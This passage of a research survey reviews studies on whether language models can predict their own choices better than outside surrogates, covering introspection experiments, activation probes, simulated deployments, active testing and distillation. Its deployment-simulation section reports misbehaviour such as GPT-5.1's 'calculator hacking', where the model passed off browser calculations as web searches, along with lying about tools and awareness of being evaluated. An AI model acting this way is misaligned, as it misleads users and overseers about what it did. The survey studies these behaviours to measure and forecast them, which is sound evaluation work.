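A model might have memorized facts about itself from the 30,000 examples. To test this, Binder and colleagues further fine-tuned the GPT-4o that had learned to predict itself, using 1,000 answers that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had given to ordinary prompts. This changed how GPT-4o behaved, but the new examples contained no questions about its behavior.

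On prompts where the model's behavior had changed, its predictions matched the new behavior 35.4% of the time and the old behavior 21.7% of the time. If the model had relied on stored facts, its predictions should have matched the old behavior more often than the new. An outside surrogate doesn't change when the target does, so someone has to collect new answers and retrain the surrogate after every update.

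*Introspective Coupling* (2026) reports a related effect in Qwen3-8B, a small open model. The researchers trained it to explain how hints affected its answers while its behavior was changing, and varied the share of training labels that agreed with its current behavior. When at least 70% agreed, its explanations fitted its current behavior better than its original behavior. At 60% or below, they fitted neither. Self-reports can follow a model's changing behavior even when some labels are wrong, but there seems to be a fairly sharp limit on how many can be wrong.

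### Self-simulation

Binder and colleagues suggest a mechanism called self-simulation. Suppose a model is asked for the second character of its continuation of "Near the summits of Mount". It might first compute the continuation internally ("Fuji") and then extract the "u", all before it writes a token. An outsider can follow the same two steps, but it starts from its own continuation, so if that is "Everest", it will answer "v".

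Self-simulation would explain why the method failed on long outputs. The trained models couldn't beat the base rate when predicting the sentiment of a movie review they would write, the name of the main character in a story, or the length of a response. A model can perhaps compute one word in a single pass through its layers, but not a whole review. The researchers offer self-simulation as a hypothesis and didn't look inside the models to test it.

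The advantage also disappeared in one case that involved no long output. Models sometimes abandon an answer when a user asks "Are you sure?", a form of sycophancy. Llama predicted whether such follow-ups or hints would sway it with 74.5% accuracy, against a base rate of 50%, but GPT-4o predicted Llama with 76.5% accuracy. Perhaps whether a model gives in depends largely on things anyone can see, such as how hard the question is or how strongly the user pushes, so an outsider can learn the pattern from examples.

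### Access compared with an equally cheap alternative

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, argue that self-knowledge should count as introspection only if it is more reliable than any process a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. In their example, someone takes a sleeping patient's temperature. The patient then wakes up, reads the thermometer and correctly reports a fever, but anyone else in the room could have made the same report.

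They tested whether four GPT and Gemini models could judge their own sampling temperature. Each model wrote a sentence and then said whether its temperature was high or low. The models nearly always answered "high" after being told to write a "crazy" sentence and "low" after being told to write a factual one, whatever the real setting. Other models that read the same sentences judged the temperature just as well as the model that had written them, and no model did better than chance.

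The cost standard suits the question of surrogates because an outsider with API access can always run the target instead. When the answer is a single word, running the target costs no more than asking it a hypothetical question. At temperature 0, the run almost always gives the right prediction, while the hypothetical question gives it half the time. Binder and colleagues concede that this leaves their tasks with no practical use. Judged strictly by cost, their result wouldn't count as introspection, although Song and colleagues cite it as evidence of privileged access.

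Self-prediction would save money if it could replace a long output. But long outputs are where the trained models failed to predict themselves.

### Information that is already in the input

Some apparent cases of self-knowledge require no access to the model's internals. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, re-examined one test of self-knowledge. Researchers compute a label for each input from the model's hidden states, show the model a series of labeled inputs, and ask it to label new ones. A model that succeeds appears to be reading its own hidden states.

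Singh and colleagues tested a simple linear classifier on the same task, using only the embeddings of the input words, taken before the model's layers had processed them. The classifier matched or beat the model. When they used shuffled data to define the labels, so that the labels no longer tracked the meaning of the text, the model's accuracy dropped almost to the base rate.

They found the same problem in a test of what happens when a prompt contradicts a fact the model learned in training, for instance by making Rome the capital of France. Earlier researchers had sorted such cases into three classes by how strongly each belief was represented inside the model. The models could predict the class with 42% to 54% accuracy, while a classifier given only the embeddings of two names, such as "France" and "Rome", reached 50% to 57%. The classifier had far more labeled examples than the 30 given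 to the models, so it wasn't necessarily better at learning the task, but its accuracy shows that the names alone contained information about the class.

Another experiment tested whether models notice when researchers inject a concept into their internal activations. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often reported such injections correctly, but they also frequently reported an injection when there was only a statement in the prompt that they were obsessed with some topic. They still couldn't tell the two cases apart when given a separate option for the second, so they may only have been detecting that something was unusual.

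These results don't overturn the cross-prediction experiment, where the outsider saw the same inputs and did worse. Singh and colleagues accept that self-simulation would be privileged access, but they object to calling it introspection in a strong sense, because that would require the model to represent its own states as such. The distinction doesn't matter to someone who only wants accurate forecasts, since a prediction made by simulation is just as useful.

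### Does similarity between models explain the advantage?

In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) objected that GPT-4o may have predicted Llama badly in Binder and colleagues' experiment simply because the two models differ so much. A model more similar to Llama might have predicted Llama as well as Llama predicted itself. They tested this objection on 21 open models, including some that differed from each other only in the random numbers used to start their training.

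The researchers used pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. For each pair they measured how much more probable a model found one sentence than the other (Direct), and how strongly it preferred that sentence when asked about grammar (Meta). They then calculated the correlation

$$r_{AB} = \text{corr}(\text{Meta}_A, \text{Direct}_B)$$

for every combination of models A and B. If models have privileged access, A's stated preferences should match its own probabilities better than those of a near-twin. After controlling for similarity, the researchers found no such effect, either here or in a second experiment on choosing the next word.

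However, they didn't fine-tune the models to report on themselves. Binder and colleagues' models also did badly before fine-tuning, so this null result is weak evidence about what trained models can do. The correlations in the grammar experiment were also weak, never exceeding 0.25 even within one model.

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained "explainer" models to describe features of Llama-3.1-8B. A feature is a direction in the model's activations that responds to a certain kind of text, such as names of cities. The researchers fed a feature directly into an explainer, which had to write what the feature responds to. They also tested the explainers on complete activations, which were not part of the training. Both scores in the table have a maximum of 100.

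| Explainer | Similarity to the target's activations | Score on features | Score on complete activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (the target) | identical | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 96.6% | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 85.3% | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 21.5% | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.1% | 70.3 | 21.1 |

The target had no advantage over Llama-3-8B, its immediate predecessor, but a large one over Qwen on complete activations. Size didn't make up for being different from the target, since the 70B model did much worse than its smaller relatives. The 70B model's scores in the table also depend on a layer that the researchers had trained beforehand to translate the target's activations into its own. Without that training, it scored 63.9 and 12.6.

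Similarity therefore explains a good part of the advantage, but it isn't really an alternative explanation to privileged access. A closely related model has nearly the same weights as the target, so it shares much of whatever access the target has.

Another of Li and colleagues' experiments is closer to predicting a choice. They added a hint such as "The answer is B" to multiple-choice questions and had models predict whether the target's answer would change without the hint, and to what. With Qwen3-8B as the target, Qwen was exactly right 83.4% of the time, compared with 58.1% for Llama-3.1-8B. With Llama as the target, Llama was exactly right 63.8% of the time, compared with 56.7% for Qwen. A correct prediction depends on which letter the target would choose without the hint, and a model predicting itself could find that out by self-simulation.

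### What a model's explanations add

A model could also help an outside predictor by explaining its choices. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested this on 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. A target judged, for example, whether a patient had heart disease, and explained its answer. Another model then predicted what the target would say about a similar patient who differed in one or two respects, first without the explanation and then with it. The researchers measured what share of the predictor's errors the explanation removed:

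$$\text{gain} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

where A is the predictor's accuracy. The gain ranged from 11% to 37%. To find out how much of it came from self-knowledge, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The target's own explanations were better for all five model families, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 points of gain. If the predictor was right 70% of the time without any explanation, 4.3 points of gain would raise its accuracy by just 1.3 percentage points.

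So another model could provide about nine-tenths of the benefit. Much of the target's behavior also remained unexplained. Random variation in Qwen3-32B's answers capped the possible gain at 77.8%, and its explanations achieved 35.6%.

### A test on behavior from real conversations

Most of these tests use short answers to artificial questions. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, looked for odd behavior in longer and more natural responses. They built CHIVE, an automated pipeline that works as follows:

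1. A target model responds to tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, 30 times each.
2. Another model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses and flags unexpected behavior.
3. An agent edits the prompt in 5 to 15 different ways and measures how often the behavior occurs after each edit.
4. A separate judge checks how well the experiments support the proposed cause.

In one case, Gemma-3-27B was asked to explain code containing the function randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 responses, it misstated the range of numbers the function returns. The error occurred in only 1 of 30 responses after the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b", so the original names had apparently misled the model.

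A predictor is given the original conversation and predicts whether a given edit would change the behavior. The correct answer is yes if the edit changed the behavior's rate by at least 50 percentage points and no if the change was at most 15 points. The edits that failed are also plausible, since the agent chose to try them.

Karvonen and colleagues then ran the cross-prediction experiment with Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For each target, both models trained on the same 23,944 examples. Each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. Claude Opus 4.8, without training on either target, did about as well or slightly better by reading the conversations. Generating the training data for Qwen cost about $26,000 in calls to Opus.

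In a further test, the researchers asked models trained on their own CHIVE data whether removing a hint would change their answer. The hint was either the user's opinion on a moral dispute or a cue in an exam question. Youden's J, calculated from the reported hit and false-alarm rates, compares the trained models with Opus:

| Target | Type of hint | J, target trained on itself | J, Opus without training |
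|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | User's opinion | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3-8B | Exam cue | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | User's opinion | 0.11 | 0.29 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Exam cue | 0.44 | 0.59 |

Opus was ahead in three of the four cases. The comparison somewhat underrates the larger Qwen model, which ranked the cases better than its J suggests but rarely answered yes. On exam questions, Opus could probably also benefit from its ability to answer them correctly.

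It is unclear why Karvonen and colleagues found no self-advantage when Li and colleagues had found one with the same two model families. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the effect may be fragile, or that a model needs more data to learn such a varied task before any private information helps. Another possible explanation is that the advantage depends on self-simulation. A model might compute one letter internally, but it can hardly compute how often some oddity would appear in 30 long responses to an edited prompt.

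The choice of test cases may also matter. The researchers filtered out unstable behavior, such as a story whose main character changes from "Sarah" to "Anna" after a trivial edit, because they didn't expect anyone to be able to predict it. A model could plausibly predict such arbitrary details of its own behavior better than outsiders can, since outsiders have no general pattern to learn.

### Reading the target's activations

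If a model does have private information about its behavior, an outsider might be able to get it by looking inside. Karvonen and colleagues gave an outside predictor three tools for reading the target's activations:

- An activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about activations.
- A natural-language autoencoder, which describes an activation in words.
- A sparse autoencoder, which breaks an activation down into features with short labels.

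None of the tools helped. With Gemma-3-27B as the target, Opus 4.8 had an AUC of 0.814 from the conversation alone and between 0.808 and 0.812 with a tool. GPT-5.5 did not improve either, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's AUC fell from 0.793 to 0.654 when it used the natural-language autoencoder. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the resulting behavior, but hardly ever connected them. The natural-language autoencoder's output explicitly included the cause in only 0.6% of the cases where the edit mattered.

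The information may still be in the activations, in a form that these tools can't extract. The researchers also didn't let the predictor change the prompt or the activations, since that would have come close to running the experiment it was supposed to predict. They point out that some outcomes may be impossible to predict without running the target.

### Where outsiders are at a disadvantage

A model's advantage in predicting itself is clearest when the prediction involves a short answer that the model could compute in a single pass and that an unrelated model would often give differently. The advantage shrinks or disappears when visible features of the situation largely determine the choice, or when the model writes a long text first. Self-simulation explains most of this pattern, but it doesn't explain why GPT-4o could predict Llama's sycophancy while Llama-3.1-8B couldn't predict how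 Qwen would respond to hints, since both tasks involve short answers.

Current frontier models often reason for thousands of tokens before they choose. A model that deliberates at length about a $5,000 offer probably can't simulate that deliberation in one pass, so there is little reason to expect its instant guess about its choice to be more accurate than a well-trained surrogate's. If the choice does depend on details specific to the model's weights, the best surrogate is likely to be a closely related model, such as an earlier one whose weights only the developer has.

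## The view that the model has to be run, at least on some inputs

If a model reasons for thousands of tokens before it chooses, neither the model nor an outsider may be able to tell in advance what it will choose. People who hold this view accept that many choices are easy to predict, but they claim that on some inputs an accurate prediction takes about as much compute as running the model. They can argue that long reasoning may have no shortcut to its result, that small changes in wording can flip an answer, and that new models can behave in ways no earlier data shows.

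### Reasoning without a shortcut

Some calculations can be split among many processors working at once, but others seem to need one step after another because each step uses the result of the one before. Computer scientists measure how far a calculation can be split up by its circuit depth, the length of the longest chain of steps that remains when unlimited processors share the work.

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) applies the idea to language models. A model computes each token in one pass through a fixed number of layers, and it can carry a result from its last layers back to its first only by writing a token. This limits the depth between two tokens, which for Gemma 3 27B is at most 11,662 elementary steps, such as adding two numbers. Over 10,000 tokens of reasoning, the depth can grow to as many as 117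 million steps.

Under widely believed conjectures, some problems that a computer can solve in reasonable time cannot be solved in few sequential steps, even with many processors working in parallel. Planning a series of actions with uncertain outcomes is one of them. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) proves that making good decisions in certain planning problems of this type requires serial computation. *Let Me Think!* (2025) reports that one long chain of thought can match exponentially many short ones, but only for the problem of deciding whether two points in a network are connected.

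A surrogate that answers in a single pass therefore can't match a target that actually solves such problems. But this doesn't show that a cheaper model can't predict the target. The theorems concern worst cases, and none shows that a bot's decision about a $5,000 offer is a problem of this kind. Brown-Cohen and colleagues studied when people can monitor a model's reasoning, and they didn't test any outside predictors. Depth also limits the number of sequential steps, not their price, and a small model that reasons for 10,000 tokens takes its steps in sequence too, at perhaps a hundredth of the cost. The target also may not need the long reasoning it writes out.

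### Stopping the target early

Researchers can test whether a model needs its reasoning by stopping it partway and checking whether the answer is already there. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) did this with DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B in *Reasoning Theater*. They trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's hidden states, to predict the final answer from the reasoning so far. On MMLU-Redux, whose questions mostly require recall, the probes were highly accurate from the start. On GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, they started near chance and improved gradually. The researchers found the same pattern when they cut off the reasoning and made the model answer at once.

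Weaker models can need the reasoning even for simple problems. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) reports a similar test of two small Qwen models on grade-school math. On problems the models eventually got right, they had the right answer after the first step less than 5% of the time.

Choices between actions may need less computation than science questions. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) predicted from a model's activations whether it would call a tool, in some cases before it had written any reasoning. When they pushed the activations toward the opposite decision, the model's choice flipped in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the benchmark, and the reasoning often justified the new choice. This is evidence against the no-shortcut argument for this kind of decision, although the shortcut uses the target model's own activations.

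Stopping early also saves money. In *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, Ashok and May (2025) had Llama-3.1-8B classify texts after writing an explanation. Their probe used the hidden state at the last prompt token to predict which class the model would eventually choose. They let the model finish only if the probe wasn't confident. Across 27 datasets, this cut inference costs by 65% on average, and accuracy fell by at most 1.4%. The probes did worse when the model's outputs were longer.

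Boppana and colleagues stopped DeepSeek-R1's reasoning once the probe was confident enough. This kept 97% of the model's performance while using 68% fewer tokens on MMLU-Redux and 50% fewer on GPQA-Diamond. The 97% figure is based on correct answers, so it doesn't show how often the early answer matched the one the model would have given if it had finished reasoning.

Other probes predict properties of the outcome. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports a signal of eventual success within the first few reasoning tokens. In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (2025), probes on partial reasoning could predict whether a 7-billion-parameter model's final response would be aligned, though earlier predictions were less accurate.

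A high AUC doesn't guarantee an early prediction. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (De Negri, Sartori and colleagues, 2026) studied responses that fall into endless repetition. A rule that only checks whether the response has reached the length limit had an almost perfect AUC, but it can't give a warning until the response is finished. In two of three small models, the paper's probes raised the first alarm before most loops began, typically 137 to 232 tokens ahead.

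All these probes need the target's hidden states, so for a closed frontier model only the developer can use them.

### Changed wording and new behavior

Small changes in wording can change a model's answer. Gemma-3-27B's mistake about randomNum(max, min) nearly disappeared when the parameters had other names. If a surrogate makes the same prediction for two wordings and the target answers them differently, the surrogate is wrong about at least one. But this shows only that answers can flip, and in the same study outside models could often tell which edits would change the target's behavior, though the researchers had filtered out the least stable cases.

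New behavior is a more serious problem for surrogates. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 sometimes used its browser tool as a calculator while presenting this as a web search, a behavior OpenAI calls calculator hacking. A surrogate trained on replies from its predecessor, GPT-5, would have had no basis for predicting it.

### Simulating a deployment

OpenAI's answer to this problem is to run the new model before release on conversations that users had with the old one. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the method, which has five steps:

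1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message (the prefix) and delete the rest.
2. Have the candidate model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies automatically for new kinds of misbehavior.
4. Have another model label each reply for every known kind of misbehavior. The share of replies with a given label is the forecast.
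5. After release, apply the same labeling to real traffic and compare the rates.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. For GPT-5.4, the researchers forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehavior. They filed forecasts before the release and revised them afterward, once they had made the simulation more realistic but before they looked at the outcomes. The table shows five of the revised forecasts as rates per 100,000 replies.

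| Behavior | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Awareness of being evaluated | 10.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation predicted the threefold rise in lying about tools, which nobody could have inferred from the old rates. It also predicted that calculator hacking would fall sharply, but its rate tripled, so the prediction was too low by a factor of 21.

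Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's usual test, which consists of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Across three releases, 13 rates of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, compared with 7 for the usual test.

The assumption that nothing will change is a harder baseline to beat. For GPT-5.4, the simulation came closer than GPT-5.2's old rates in 11 of the 20 categories, but its overall score was no better, even though using the old rates as a forecast required no runs. The simulation was closer in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. Running the model therefore helped mainly where its behavior had changed, and nobody knows beforehand where that will be.

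Across 60 pairs of behavior and release, forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This high correlation partly reflects the fact that some behaviors are about a hundred times as common as others in every release. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 when GPT-5.2's rates are used as the forecast.

Most of the largest errors seem to come from the simulated environment. When the researchers replayed conversations from GPT-5.4's own deployment, the model still behaved differently than it had for real users. Without that mismatch, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Even a forecast made by running the target therefore needs tools and settings that match those in deployment to be accurate.

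Agents make this harder because their actions depend on files and websites that keep changing, and it would be dangerous to let an untested model act on live systems. Williams and colleagues used another language model to simulate the tools' responses. With only the basic simulator, a judge model mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about the rate expected from guessing, when the simulator had access to the original run, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only network services.

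Real conversations also make it less obvious to the model that someone is testing it. When asked to sort conversations into tests and real use, GPT-5.2 labeled 5.1% of simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones and at least 98.9% of traditional tests.

The researchers found that the audit in step 3 would have caught calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release. This is encouraging, but calculator hacking is a single, fairly common behavior, and they ran the audit after the fact. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviors that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. The method also simulates only one reply per conversation, and users may ask a more capable model for different things than they did in old conversations.

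### What outside evaluators can do

Outsiders don't have OpenAI's private conversations, but they can replay public ones. Williams and colleagues tested this with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a 2023–2024 collection from people who used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for free and agreed to share their chats. The resulting forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in a given category 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

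Outsiders usually can't read a frontier model's full reasoning either. The labeling model normally sees that reasoning when it labels misbehavior such as deception. Hiding it raised the average error for those labels from 2.5 to 3.1, which could be due to chance. An outsider can therefore get a rough idea of which problems are common. It is less clear whether this works for other companies' models, since WildChat contains only ChatGPT conversations.

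The method isn't cheap. At $40 per million output tokens, 100,000 replies of 1,000 tokens each cost $4,000, or ten times that if the model reasons at length.

### Correcting a small number of runs

A surrogate can reduce the number of runs without replacing the target. Suppose someone wants to know how often the target refuses across a large pool of N prompts. They run the cheap surrogate on all of them and the target on a random sample of n. The sample may happen to contain unusually few of the prompts that the surrogate flags as likely refusals. The target's refusal rate in the sample is then probably too low, and one can correct it:

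$$\hat{\mu} = \bar{Y}_n - \beta\,(\bar{S}_n - \bar{S}_N)$$

Here $\bar{Y}_n$ is the target's average in the sample, and $\bar{S}_n$ and $\bar{S}_N$ are the surrogate's averages in the sample and in the whole pool. The number β sets the size of the correction. Statisticians call the surrogate's score a control variate.

If the pool is so large that $\bar{S}_N$ has no meaningful error, the variance of the estimate is

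$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\sigma^2 - 2\beta\,\mathrm{Cov}(Y,S) + \beta^2\sigma_S^2\right)$$

where σ² is the variance of the target's results and σ_S² that of the surrogate's. The best choice is β = Cov(Y,S)/σ_S², which gives

$$\frac{(1-\rho^2)\,\sigma^2}{n}$$

where ρ is the correlation between the two models' results. With ρ = 0.9, only 19% of the variance remains, so 1,000 runs of the target are as informative as about 5,300 without the surrogate. This is the best case, since in practice one has to estimate β from the same runs.

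A bad surrogate saves few real runs, but it doesn't bias the estimate, because the real runs correct its mistakes. When the behavior is rare, even a fairly good surrogate may save few runs. For example, if the target refuses 50 of 1,000 prompts, and a predictor catches 40 of those refusals with 95 false alarms, its predictions have a correlation of only 0.45 with the target's refusals, so 80% of the variance remains.

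### Choosing which inputs to run

A control variate corrects a random sample afterward. Active testing instead uses the surrogate to choose the sample. It picks the inputs that are likely to be most informative more often, and then gives each of them less weight so that the estimate stays unbiased. If an input i has probability $q_i$ of being the next pick and the target's error on it is $\ell_i$, the estimate from M picks is

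$$\hat{R} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{\ell_{i_m}}{N q_{i_m}}$$

In a pool of 1,000, an input with the average probability of being picked, 0.001, has a weight of 1, and one four times as likely to be picked has a weight of 0.25. This simple version allows the same input to be picked twice. Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, never pick an input twice, so they use slightly different weights.

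They estimated how well Llama 2 70B and other models classify texts, for example by sentiment. They used Llama 2 7B as a surrogate, with a few labeled examples in its prompt and no further training. The standard method picks the inputs on which the surrogate and the target disagree most. Across models and datasets, picking inputs this way reduced the squared error of the estimate by 32% compared with picking them at random. A surrogate a tenth of the target's size worked well. A control variate would need a correlation of about 0.57 to achieve the same reduction in error.

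This procedure saves the work of labeling the right answers, but it still runs the target on the whole pool to find the disagreements. Berrada and colleagues therefore also tried picking the inputs the surrogate was most uncertain about and running the target only on those. This worked surprisingly well for the 70B model. When the right answers were already available, picking inputs that the surrogate got badly wrong beat random picks on three of four datasets and roughly matched them on the fourth.

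Active testing can fail when labels are wrong, because a mislabeled input looks like an informative one. It did poorly on a set of movie reviews with the 70B model as both surrogate and target. The researchers inspected the 45 inputs with the highest errors and found that 75% were mislabeled. The models are also old, and the tasks have only a few possible answers.

*CELEUS* combines the two ideas. It uses the surrogate's estimate for each unchecked input, corrects the total with weighted results from the checked ones, and stops once the confidence interval is narrow enough. Ordinary confidence intervals lose their guarantee when they are monitored to decide when to stop, but the intervals in *CELEUS* remain valid. The table shows how many inputs each method had to check to reach an interval 5 percentage points wide.

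| Dataset | Random picks, standard interval | *CELEUS* without a surrogate | *CELEUS* |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 6,889 | 3,844 | 3,156 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 8,144 | 5,110 | 3,242 |
| AG News (topics) | 15,336 | 8,298 | 5,840 |

The full method in *CELEUS* needs 54% to 62% fewer checks than the standard one, but most of the saving comes from better statistics. The surrogate and the choice of inputs together save 18% to 37% of the checks that remain. *CELEUS* counts labels rather than runs, because it runs the target model on the entire pool in advance. The method would help someone who pays people to grade answers far more than someone who wants to avoid running the model.

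### Estimating rare failures

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* estimates the probability of behavior too rare to appear in a random sample by raising a threshold in steps. One example is the probability that Claude Sonnet 4.6, at high reasoning effort, writes at least 20,000 tokens in response to a short prompt. A tenth of its first 1,000 responses exceeded 878 tokens. The researchers then generated variations of the prompts that led to those longer responses, and a tenth of the new set exceeded 1,719 tokens. In the next set, a tenth exceeded 8,118, and in the last one 33.5% reached 20,000. Multiplying these fractions (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335) gives an estimate of about 1 in 3,000. This took 3,700 runs, in which plain sampling would have found about one case. In four tests on open models where direct sampling was feasible, the two methods agreed closely.

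The surrogate here only supplies the vocabulary used to turn random numbers into 40-token prompts. It makes no predictions about the target, which is unusual for a surrogate. It was either the target itself or a separate model of 0.5 or 0.6 billion parameters. The estimates depend heavily on this choice because different surrogates produce different prompts. Nemotron Nano 9B wrote at least 20,000 tokens in 54.5% of cases when the prompts came from its own vocabulary, but in only 0.93% when they came from Qwen3-0.6B's.

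The researchers describe such probabilities as a way to compare models on the same prompts, not as estimates of how often a failure will occur in use. The prompts are very different from ordinary requests; the provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial ones sent to Claude Sonnet 4.6.

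## Does a model trained on another's answers make the same choices?

The most direct way to build a surrogate is to train it on the target's answers. If the target's behavior is regular, a surrogate trained on enough examples should come close to the noise ceiling. If the target has privileged access to its own behavior, the surrogate should level off well below that ceiling, as GPT-4o did when Binder and colleagues trained it to predict Llama. If some answers require long reasoning with no shortcut, a small surrogate should keep getting those wrong, however many examples it is trained on.

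### What the student trains on

When an API returns only text, the student learns to make the recorded answers as probable as possible. For a prompt x to which the target gave the answer y*, it minimizes

$$L_{\text{text}} = -\log P_S(y^* \mid x)$$

where $P_S$ is the probability that the student assigns to an answer. Suppose the target accepts a certain offer 70% of the time and happened to accept it on the one recorded run. The loss on this example is lowest if the student accepts with certainty. The student can still learn the 70% from many similar offers, about three in ten of which the target rejected, but only if it treats those offers as alike.

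When the API also returns token probabilities, the student can learn from the whole distribution:

$$L_{\text{prob}} = -\sum_{y} P_T(y \mid x)\,\log P_S(y \mid x)$$

Here $P_T$ is the target's probability. This loss is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the target's, so the student can learn the 70% from one example. Longer texts have too many possible versions to sum over, so researchers apply the formula to one token at a time.

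They often soften the probabilities as well. A model computes a raw score $z_i$ for each option and converts the scores into probabilities:

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}$$

If two options have scores of 5 and 1, a temperature of τ = 1 gives them probabilities of 98% and 2%, while τ = 4 gives them 73% and 27%. At the higher temperature, the student learns more about how the target ranks the options it rarely chooses.

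Having the teacher's probabilities seems to help. In *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025) distilled a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters into one with 0.5 billion. The student got 52.8% of math problems right on average without a teacher, 56.9% when it learned from the teacher's text alone, and 60.9% and 63.2% with two methods that use probabilities.

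These figures measure accuracy, not agreement with the teacher. Neither loss uses the right answer, but people usually report accuracy because most of them distill a model to get a small one that does well on tests.

### Equal scores, different answers

Imagine two models that each get 80 out of 100 yes/no questions right. How often they agree depends on where their errors fall.

| Where the errors fall | Both right | Both wrong | Agreement |
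|---|---|---|---|
| On the same 20 questions | 80 | 20 | 100% |
| Independently of each other | 64 | 4 | 68% |
| Never on the same question | 60 | 0 | 60% |

If a student model and its teacher have accuracies a and b on a set of yes/no questions, and a + b is at least 1, the share of questions on which they agree can be anything from a + b − 1 to 1 − |a − b|. If both score 80%, for example, they could still give different answers to up to 40% of the questions.

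Two models that both score high, however, must agree on most questions. If each is right 97% of the time, they agree on at least 94% of questions, even if neither has learned from the other. High agreement on an easy test is therefore weak evidence that a student has copied its teacher. When choices have no right answer, researchers can't compare accuracy and have to measure agreement directly.

### Students that could match their teacher but don't

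In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) measured how often student models agree with the teacher they were trained on, mostly using image classifiers. A student and teacher can also agree because both are right, so the researchers trained other students on a different teacher in the same way. If those students agree with the original teacher as often as its own students do, then its own students have learned nothing specific to it.

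On an easy task, recognizing handwritten digits, a small network distilled with enough examples agreed with its teacher on over 99% of test images. Agreement was much lower on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. The researchers trained a ResNet-20 network to imitate another ResNet-20, so the student had the capacity to match its teacher, but it agreed with the teacher on only 77% of test images.

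Larger networks did somewhat better. When a single network learned from a group of five, the best training method reached 86% agreement. Students of a different teacher often agreed with the original teacher nearly as well as its own students did.

Stanton and colleagues then looked for the cause. Additional training images raised agreement on the test only modestly, and they made it harder for the student to match the teacher on the training images. In a separate experiment with ResNet-20, agreement on the training images was 79% after the usual 300 passes through the data and only 83% after 5,000.

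How closely the student matched the teacher depended on the weights it started from. The researchers started the student's training from a mix of the teacher's final weights and random ones. When the teacher's weights made up 25% of the mix or less, the student settled on a different solution from the teacher's. At 37.5%, it reached nearly 100% agreement with the teacher on the training images. Starting from the weights the teacher had before its own training didn't help.

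An outsider's accuracy can level off even when it has the same architecture as the target and only the difficulty of training keeps it from matching the target. The plateau in GPT-4o's predictions of Llama is therefore weaker evidence for privileged access than it looks. The finding that each model predicted itself better than the other model did still holds, because both went through the same kind of training.

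The networks were small by current standards, and most started from random weights, whereas language-model students usually start from a pretrained model. But Stanton and colleagues also found low agreement in a test on classifying movie reviews by sentiment.

### Agreement between language models

Ramesh and colleagues measured how often distilled students of up to 7 billion parameters gave the same final answer as their teacher. They compared each student with a copy of the same small model fine-tuned on the tasks without the teacher.

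| Student and teacher | Test | Agreement without distillation | Agreement after distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B, 14B | AddSub (simple arithmetic) | 71.4% | 81.8% |
| Qwen 0.5B, 14B | MultiArith (arithmetic in several steps) | 73.7% | 84.7% |
| Qwen 0.5B, 14B | ARC-Challenge (school science) | 50.9% | 54.4% |
| Llama 1B, 8B | MultiArith | 62.5% | 71.5% |
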